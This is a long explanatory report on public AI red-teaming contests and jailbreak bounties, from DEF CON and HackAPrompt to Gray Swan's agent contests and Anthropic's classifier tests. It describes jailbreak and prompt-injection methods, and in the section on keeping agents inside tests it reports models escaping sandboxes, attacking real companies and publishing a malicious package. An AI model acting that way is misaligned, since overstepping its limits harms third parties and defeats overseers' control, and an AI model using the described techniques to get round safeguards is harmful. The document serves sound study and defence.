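AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, had hosted Twitter's contest at DEF CON. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, its founder, Sven Cattell, describes planning the next event. The organisers first planned to test image generators, but switched to text because disturbing images affect people more strongly. A few developers were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People immediately began publishing ways around its safeguards, and the developers' lawyers and press officers assumed that AI Village wanted to do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event.

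Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, helped revive the plan with a trial for 30 community college students that March. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported the idea because it fitted the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public. With its backing, the organisers persuaded the developers to take part. Chowdhury, who had left Twitter and co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges. The White House announced the event on 4 May.

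Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models. During negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing what participants found.

During a July rehearsal at Howard University, the organisers needed about one grader for every five participants. Cattell could not grade some submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that more than one person needed to decide the final marks.

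### Twenty-one challenges in 50 minutes

The event ran for two and a half days in August 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students. Each had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, which left less than two and a half minutes per challenge for anyone who tried them all.

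Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had met a challenge, and judges awarded points for successful submissions. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, came first, with 21 of his 24 submissions accepted.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 challenges and the number of conversations about each. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives success rates for some of them:

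| What the participant had to make the model do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number, or grant administrator rights (two challenges) | 3,728 | More than half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently through "overcorrection" | 191 | 40% |
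| Say that one group of people is worth less than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Other challenges asked participants to get instructions for secretly watching someone, or to make the model claim to be human or a licensed therapist. Two asked for harmful responses through "prompt injection", the organisers' term for what are now usually called jailbreaks. One required a known technique and the other a new one. But much of the list was about mistakes, such as getting a sum wrong, which fail the user but are not failures of a safeguard.

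Participants had 17,469 conversations and made 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. Neither percentage measures the chance that a given attack will work, because participants chose which conversations to submit and presumably left out most of their obvious failures. Someone who succeeded in one of ten conversations might have submitted only that one.

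The figures cannot be used to rank the developers either. According to the organisers' transparency report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the developer behind each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. All of these models are now obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

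The report's findings about how people succeeded have aged better. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts, and familiar role-playing tricks mostly failed. However, the report lists some other role play and requests for stories among the strategies that worked. Participants did best by including a false claim in an ordinary question. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one person asked about the economic effects of it being the world's biggest, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore. Someone who believed the claim could have asked the same question and received the same misinformation.

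Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. That conclusion is justified for misinformation, a large part of the challenge list, but not for help with weapons. The list did not cover weapons, and people who ask for such help are usually trying to get around the safeguards.

### Reports against a model card in 2024

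AI Village changed the format for August 2024 and asked for written reports showing that a model tended to misbehave. The organisers argued in their announcement that a developer could dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, because nobody expects a language model to be right every time.

Their target was OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to filter harmful requests and answers. Participants received a "model card", a document describing what the system was for and how well it should perform. They had to find a "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope described in the card. This definition covers biased answers and false legal citations, which can do harm without any attacker.

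*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The judges considered whether a reported flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The platform recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide cases where the model had behaved well.

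According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If a tester asks 20 such questions and the answers are independent, a model that fails exactly 5% of the time, as the card allows, will give at least one bad answer in about 64% of such tests, but four or more in fewer than 2%. One bad answer is therefore almost no evidence against the card's claim, but four are good evidence against it. This reasoning holds only if the tester did not choose the questions because they had already produced bad answers.

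Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, describes learning this approach in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He began with a jailbreak that got advice on a biological attack by switching between languages and formats. The judges asked for statistics, and he earned a small bounty. An organiser then helped him see that he should attack the claims on the card. He noticed that it said nothing about legal advice, so he began asking OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it readily made up their contents.

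His first report on this had eight prompts and a success rate for each. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. He won the prize for the best single submission, and the Allen Institute changed the card to warn users not to rely on the model for professional advice. McGregor and colleagues note that another of the institute's documents already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it.

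### What went wrong in triage

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges made quick checks first and read a report in full only if it passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the reported flaw was insignificant. Usually the participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure, which might have earned a reward in a software bounty.

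During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw, to keep people engaged. But participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, and the judges soon had too many $50 claims, so they stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the day.

One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his early jailbreaks. He then received $50 awards, but was frustrated again when single jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several conversations with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence, won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend rewarding single examples within strict limits.

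The judges' higher standard makes sense for testing a claim about a rate. It is less suitable for dangerous information. Even if a model refuses 95% of the time, a single jailbreak can matter a great deal, because an attacker who wants a recipe for a poison may need only one correct answer.

The organisers also caused a problem by connecting WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way, which the judges discovered while reading reports. When the filter detected a harmful request, it was supposed to guarantee a refusal. Instead, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and most participants were attacking the filter. Many of their reports therefore partly reflected a setting that participants could not see and the judges had not expected. The problem illustrates why Microsoft's team tests whole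 systems.

The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful, which could depend on who the user was and which country's laws and norms applied. They could consult lawyers and other specialists. On the second day, they required all submissions to be in English because they had trouble grading those in Japanese and Korean.

Some participants made arguments that their own data contradicted. The software gave them no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their labels in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues thought adding such labels would help more than any other single improvement. They also suggested publishing successful reports during the event as examples and filtering submissions by researchers' track records, as bounty platforms do.

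### Publicity and "security theater"

Feffer and Sinha used the phrase "security theater" to criticize the presentation of red teaming as a remedy for every risk, not to criticize public events in particular. The 2023 contest was one of six exercises they examined, and AI developers ran the other five. They pointed out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without settling who should take part, how to report the results or whether red teaming was enough by itself.

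Some of their more specific criticisms do apply to the 2023 event. They argued that crowds with little time tend to choose risks where success is easy, and may leave harder ones untested. The organisers' data partly support this. The three most popular challenges accounted for 31% of conversations and the three least popular for 5%. But ease of success cannot fully explain the choices, since more people tried to make models excuse human rights violations, the hardest challenge in the table, than tried to get false information about the law. The least popular challenges involved comparing answers about two groups, checking facts about citizens' rights and working in a second language. Participants had only 50 minutes, so they may have avoided slow work.

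*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House's science office, stated that the 2023 contest had shown that outside red teaming could be effective at identifying new risks. Mislove wrote this in the month of the contest, while the organisers were still analysing the results. Two years later, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* stated that the contest had not led to the discovery of unknown flaws or insights into improving models. The organisers' later judgement is more convincing because they had every reason to present their own event favourably.

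The organisers had other aims, which the event met more fully. Eight competing developers let strangers attack their models under common rules, which the companies' lawyers had resisted a few months earlier. More than 2,000 people also got some practice at making a chatbot fail. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats this sort of public awareness as a purpose of red teaming in itself. That purpose is reasonable, but the organisers never measured whether the models were safe, so the event doesn't support a government or company that cites it as evidence of safety.

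The 2024 event is harder to dismiss as publicity than the 2023 one. CSET called it "less flashy and more procedural". The organisers said beforehand that they wanted to see how the reporting process would break down, and then published an account of its failures. Participants also found jailbreaks that the safety programme for OLMo and WildGuard had not accounted for.

Even so, the results are weaker evidence about OLMo than the number of reports might suggest. McGregor and colleagues admit that the organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious for the model to meet. They also argue that the new warning about legal advice makes harm much less likely among responsible users. This assumes that users read the card, which a lawyer in a hurry might not do.

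### Later public tests

AI Village learned from the 2024 event that some of the evaluations behind the model card, which it had assumed were accurate, were faulty and gave false assurance. These evaluations are sets of test inputs with code to check the answers. Developers had also found the results of both events difficult to use at scale. In 2025 AI Village declared that "AI red teaming is broken" and made evaluations the subject of its third event, which offered bounties for showing errors or gaps in them.

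Other organisers also used large crowds but offered more money and time. In 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute that drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and paid out $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025). Some of the people behind the 2024 event later worked on permanent systems for reporting AI flaws.

Singapore has continued to hold public tests in several languages. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, compares attempts to get a system to reveal protected information in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Participants working in English needed more than an hour and used 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. DEF CON's English-only rule in 2024 would have excluded such a finding from the competition.

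## Prize contests: HackAPrompt and the Gray Swan Arena

Participants at DEF CON had 50 minutes with a model in 2023 and two days in 2024. Other organisers have run online contests that lasted weeks and offered larger prizes. A contest's organiser chooses the target models, what counts as a success, who judges the attacks, what the prizes reward and who receives the attacks afterwards. These choices affect what contestants try, and so what the results can show.

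### HackAPrompt

HackAPrompt attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten challenges modelled on real applications, such as a bot that translates English into Spanish. Each challenge had instructions with a blank space where contestants could type anything. They had to make the model abandon its task and print either "I have been PWNED" or a secret key hidden in the instructions.

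Because the target was an exact, harmless phrase, a program could judge entries instead of people, and the contest did not fill a database with dangerous material. But models are not trained to refuse harmless phrases. Schulhoff and colleagues argued that someone who can force a model to print one phrase may be able to force it to print others, including commands to a connected tool. That is plausible for commands but less convincing for weapons advice, which developers specifically train models to refuse.

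Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. The organisers ran each submitted prompt again, with as little randomness as possible, before scoring it. A successful prompt earned

*d* × (100,000 − length in tokens)

where *d* was the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10. The organisers doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT, which had been harder to fool in trials. They wanted short prompts, but a 500-token prompt lost only 0.5% of its points, so length mattered mainly between people who had solved the same challenges.

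The bonus probably had more effect. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences, but it received only 10% of the prompts in the practice area. ChatGPT received 49%, and FLAN-T5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%.

Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought their instructions were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution. In the practice area, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of about 42,000 official entries. The official rate was higher because contestants, like those at DEF CON in 2023, chose which attempts to submit.

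### How the Arena's contests work

Gray Swan opened its Arena, a website for such contests, in September 2024. Mateusz Dziemian, one of its researchers, advertised $40,000 in bounties for the first one, which began on 7 September. In an interview with Kahn (2026) for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that open models from Chinese developers often failed within minutes. He said OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

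In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with AISI that targeted agents, which can use tools such as email or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a policy the agent had to follow. In one, contestants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Contestants also tried to make agents adopt a harmful goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. They could address the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read.

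A program can't check for all of these outcomes as easily as for a fixed phrase, so an AI judge gave an immediate verdict. Contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. They had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack, so appeals could correct only wrongful rejections. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to choose attacks for further tests.

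The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the prize money as follows:

| What earned the prize | Total | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by number of different successes | $86,000 | Breadth, with speed as the tie-breaker |
| A share of a pool divided among all successes | $45,000 | Continued effort by people outside the top ranks |
| Being first to defeat a model in every scenario of a weekly round | $25,800 | Speed and breadth |
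| Finding harmless requests that agents refused | $10,000 | Reports of excessive caution |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 | Recruitment |

A second success in the same scenario against the same model earned nothing extra, which discouraged people from submitting variations of one attack. The prize for needless refusals is unusual, and it is useful because a developer could make an agent look very secure by having it refuse almost everything. None of these prizes directly rewarded originality, but at a small Gray Swan contest at DEF CON in 2025, a panel awarded four $250 prizes for the most interesting attacks.

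The organizers also hid the models' names, banned automated tools and required contestants to keep their attacks private for 30 days after the event. The ban on automation made the contest fairer but less realistic, since criminals can use any available tool.

### What contestants found in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people carried out more than 62,000 successful attacks, and about one in every 29 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, but this is measured per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Every model failed repeatedly, and contestants found at least one successful attack for every forbidden behaviour.

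Afterwards the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario made models break their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. The test was deliberately hard, since every attack had already worked on some model.

Many of the attacks transferred, meaning they also worked on models they had not been written for. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share between 15% and 50%. Attacks that had defeated the most resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and then try it on another's.

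Larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but very different failure rates. More capable models did somewhat better on average, though the relationship was weak. The contest could not isolate the effect of size, because developers also train their models differently. OpenAI's o3 may also have looked weaker because it was added late, after contestants had practiced for weeks.

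The later contest that CAISI helped analyse produced similar results. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful without its final answer revealing this to the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge checked the answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

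Capability again explained little of the difference in how well models resisted attacks. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Gemini and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable was also the most resistant, which suggests that each developer's training methods matter more than capability.

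Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it came from. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had defeated Opus, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks they reran from Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus. Developers have since released stronger models, so the individual rates are dated, but the pattern is still useful to a company choosing a test model, because an attack that works on a weak model may reveal little about a strong one.

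Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, while AISI and CAISI received the full set. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, and none had worked on a closed model. HackAPrompt had published its whole collection, but its prompts produced a harmless phrase. Many of the Arena's attacks could still have worked against products in use.

### Defences that failed against people who adapted

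Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a defence can block every attack in the collection and still miss small variations on them. MIT's repairs to Multics likewise stopped known attacks but not variations on them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Sander Schulhoff, HackAPrompt's lead organiser. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences. When the team adapted its automated attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

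The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The contestants collectively succeeded every time, even with limited information about the systems.

The contestants succeeded collectively, meaning that each case needed only one success among all of them. A typical contestant would have done much worse, but a defence on a public product also has to withstand its best attackers, so the collective result is more relevant. Nasr and colleagues found that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, and recommended them as one part of a wider defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an attack can fool an AI judge as well as the model it targets.

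### The 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan reopened a redesigned Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The $300,000 in prizes came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, a developer of open models. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to compete. In 2024 contestants could just argue with a chatbot, and the most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent may involve planting text on a website or posting an image to a forum, and setting up the test takes much more technical skill. The models have also become harder to fool. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, and Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested.

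Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises, training certificates and a way for participants to work on tests for its clients. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate studying a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. Even so, a shrinking pool of contestants would make results harder to interpret, because finding fewer attacks could mean that the models had improved or that the best attackers had stopped entering.

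### Keeping the agents inside the test

An agent that can attack computers poses a risk to other people while it is being tested. The new Arena's rules require a human contestant to direct each agent. Gray Swan bars contestants from the current contest and future ones if they ignore an agent that is doing things it shouldn't. The 2025 ban on automation was meant to keep the contest fair, and the new rules are also meant to keep agents under human control.

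The agents work in sandboxes, simulated environments isolated from real systems. Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of the sandboxes, and the company monitors agents for signs that one has found an unknown flaw and escaped. Public contestants get only models with safeguards. Gray Swan sometimes removes the safeguards in private contests, where it vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit some of their jailbreak bounties to people they invite.

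Three months before the relaunch, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test. The models then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

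In all three cases, the model was trying to find a piece of information hidden on another machine, a common exercise in security training. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Axios' *Anthropic's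 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for about three months.

These were tests of hacking ability rather than prize contests, but the Arena's precautions address the same failures. Trying to escape from the sandbox before a test might reveal an open internet connection or a flaw like the one OpenAI's models used. Live monitoring could have caught Anthropic's incidents in April. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

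A human operator might also have helped. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, and tried several ways to get money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. But an agent can act faster than a person can read, so an operator is a poor substitute for a secure sandbox.

The instructions also failed to limit where the model could look. Penmoor's testers had a list of addresses they could attack and asked before going beyond it. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It has since commissioned METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that AISI reported during its testing of Mythos 5.

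### Schneier's objection to contests

Companies used prize contests to advertise their security long before language models existed. In his cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) called them "a terrible way to demonstrate security". He imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could break into his home and steal a book. If nobody did, that wouldn't prove his home was secure, because the best burglars might not have heard of the offer or might have been busy.

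Schneier gave three reasons for his view. Organisers often set arbitrary rules and withhold information that a real attacker could obtain. Nobody controls the analysis, so ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things. And the prizes are usually too small to attract experts. At $125 an hour, $10,000 would pay a specialist for only two weeks.

In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes challenging strangers to make his assistant reveal a secret file by email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. He wrote that he was now less worried about prompt injection.

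If each email had an independent 0.05% chance of success, there would be only about a 5% chance of 6,000 failures in a row, so the failures suggest a very low success rate under the challenge's conditions. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so most contestants could not learn from their failures. For part of the challenge it also read emails in batches, and an obvious attack made it treat the ones that followed as suspicious. The result is therefore some evidence about casual attacks on this particular assistant, which used Claude Opus 4.6, but very little about a patient attacker who can see how it responds.

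The organisers of the larger AI contests have a different purpose. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do, and that contests supply new attacks and a way to compare models. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest meant to improve defences and raise awareness of prompt injection.

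This is a good reply if the goal is to collect attacks. A successful attack is informative even if the contest was poorly controlled, and Schneier himself accepted that well-run contests can produce useful information. His own company was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of its encryption method, Twofish, without specifying what the criticism had to achieve.

Comparing models requires more care, because the effort spent attacking each one has to be controlled. In the contest on hidden instructions, the organisers disguised the models' names and varied their order for each contestant. Most models also faced between 130 and 160 different people, so the large gap between Opus and Gemini was probably real. But a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the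 five each came from a single person.

Contestants could also see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would often have to guess. Partly for this reason, Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as measures of security in actual use.

Schneier's point about money seems weaker for language models. The 2025 agent contest offered about $86 per participant, less than an hour's pay at his 1998 rate, and still drew 1.8 million attempts. Trying a prompt takes far less work than analysing a cipher, though that difference may shrink as attacks on agents require more expertise. FAR.AI has tried to estimate directly how much it costs to find a jailbreak.

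Sponsors can still treat a contest as evidence of security, the use Schneier criticised. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open model, lists Indirect Prompt Injection Black under "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations". The contest can give Reflection AI attacks to study and a comparison with other models. If the company treats a low success rate as assurance that Beam is secure, it is inferring security from attackers' failures, as in Schneier's example of the unstolen book.

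## Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer bounties for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole list of questions about biological or chemical weapons. These are much rarer than the successes rewarded in Gray Swan's Arena, where contestants could win money for dozens of different ones. Anthropic began offering its bounties in August 2024 and OpenAI in July 2025. Anthropic has since published detailed results, including some cases in which participants beat its safeguards. OpenAI has published its rules but not its results.

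### One technique for every question

Both companies write a list of harmful questions, usually five to ten. Outsiders apply, and the company chooses participants based on their experience. Those it accepts sign a confidentiality agreement and look for one technique that gets the model to answer every question. The company then decides whether the answers are good enough. The main exception to this design was a public demonstration that Anthropic held in 2025.

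A fixed list of questions makes judging easier, because Anthropic and OpenAI can decide in advance what a harmful answer to each question would contain, and they know that everyone attempted the same task. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges had to work out for each report whether the behaviour was harmful at all. But ten questions cover very little of biology or chemistry, so a developer could end up protecting those ten answers better than others. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of Anthropic's eight questions partway through their series of tests.

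Anthropic and OpenAI pay little for a technique that gets a single bad answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains why. Its main concern is people without scientific training, who could make a weapon only if a model helped them at almost every step. They would need detailed answers, and the answers would have to be reliable because a novice cannot tell when one is wrong. Only a universal jailbreak could provide all of this.

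Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process that has *N* steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful participant got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If every step requires a detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the process is

0.6ᴺ

That is about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. Sharma and colleagues' version also allows for partial answers, and they stress that it is only an illustration.

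OpenAI reasons similarly. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a report on the product's risks and safeguards, OpenAI estimated that causing severe harm would take an attacker weeks or months of persistent questioning, giving the company many chances to refuse requests or ban the account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that an attacker would probably need repeated help with problems specific to their work, so a single answer that slips past one safeguard is less worrying.

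This argument is convincing when the attacker is a novice with no other source of help. But real attackers can look up a missing answer or try a different jailbreak when one fails, so failing at one step is less final than the formula implies. The argument is weakest for a trained biologist who lacks only one piece of information. OpenAI's threat model includes experts as well as novices, but an expert might need only a narrow jailbreak that earns little or nothing in these bounties.

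### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers who found safety problems in its released models when *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a second scheme in August 2024. The new scheme, also run with HackerOne, tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

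The safeguards were called Constitutional Classifiers, after a "constitution" that lists what the model may and may not discuss. In Anthropic's example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues had a language model with no refusal training use such a list to write large numbers of harmful and harmless questions and answers. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used them to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier reassessed the model's answer after every token, so it could cut off a harmful answer partway through.

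About 800 people applied to attack the system, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405. They estimate that 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, these participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

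The team estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This is why Anthropic usually describes the test as "over 3,000 hours".

Sharma and colleagues used a pass mark of half an unprotected model's score, which Cunningham and colleagues later adopted. One language model wrote the marking scheme from the main points of the unprotected model's answers, and another used it to score the participants' answers.

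Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all of their reports.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work. Schneier's complaint that prizes are too small to attract experts may apply here, although participants also had a chance at $15,000.

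The results are less reassuring when the participants' reports are combined. Even the most resistant question had four reports with a passing answer, and the easiest had more than 30, so the group as a whole had passing answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Some participants had reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others had got very long answers that scored points because of their length. That is plausible, but the team used the same marking scheme to conclude that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and it admits that the scheme could err in either direction.

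One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The team found that a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier detected harmful content, so it did not count the report. Excluding it was fair for judging the classifiers, but it overstated the security of the whole system, since a real attacker could have used the bug.

### What the safeguards cost

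The tested system was also far too strict to sell. It would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with classifiers based on a smaller model, a much longer list of harmless topics and different thresholds for blocking. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. A version covering the broader list of weapons from the first test wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

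The new classifiers reduced the success rate of a fixed set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but Nasr and colleagues later found that tests using fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When the paper appeared, people had not yet tested the practical system as extensively as the one Anthropic could not use, which they had spent thousands of hours attacking.

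### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

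The company counted 339 participants, who together had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. All 339 passed the first level. Nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days, but three individuals and a team of two did on the sixth and seventh.

| Winner | Result |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | First to pass all levels with a universal jailbreak |
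| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all levels |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed all levels with a "borderline-universal" jailbreak |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all levels |

Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, of which $25,000 went to the two who had not qualified for the advertised prizes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that Tagliabue and Aldana used several separate jailbreaks. Senft-Grupp's technique needed significant changes for some questions, and for the last one he had to supply parts of the answer himself. Anthropic therefore had to decide how much an attacker can adjust a technique before it becomes a different one. Bounty hunters and companies face a similar question when they disagree about whether two reports describe the same flaw.

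The successful methods were fairly ordinary. According to Anthropic, the best ones included codes, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

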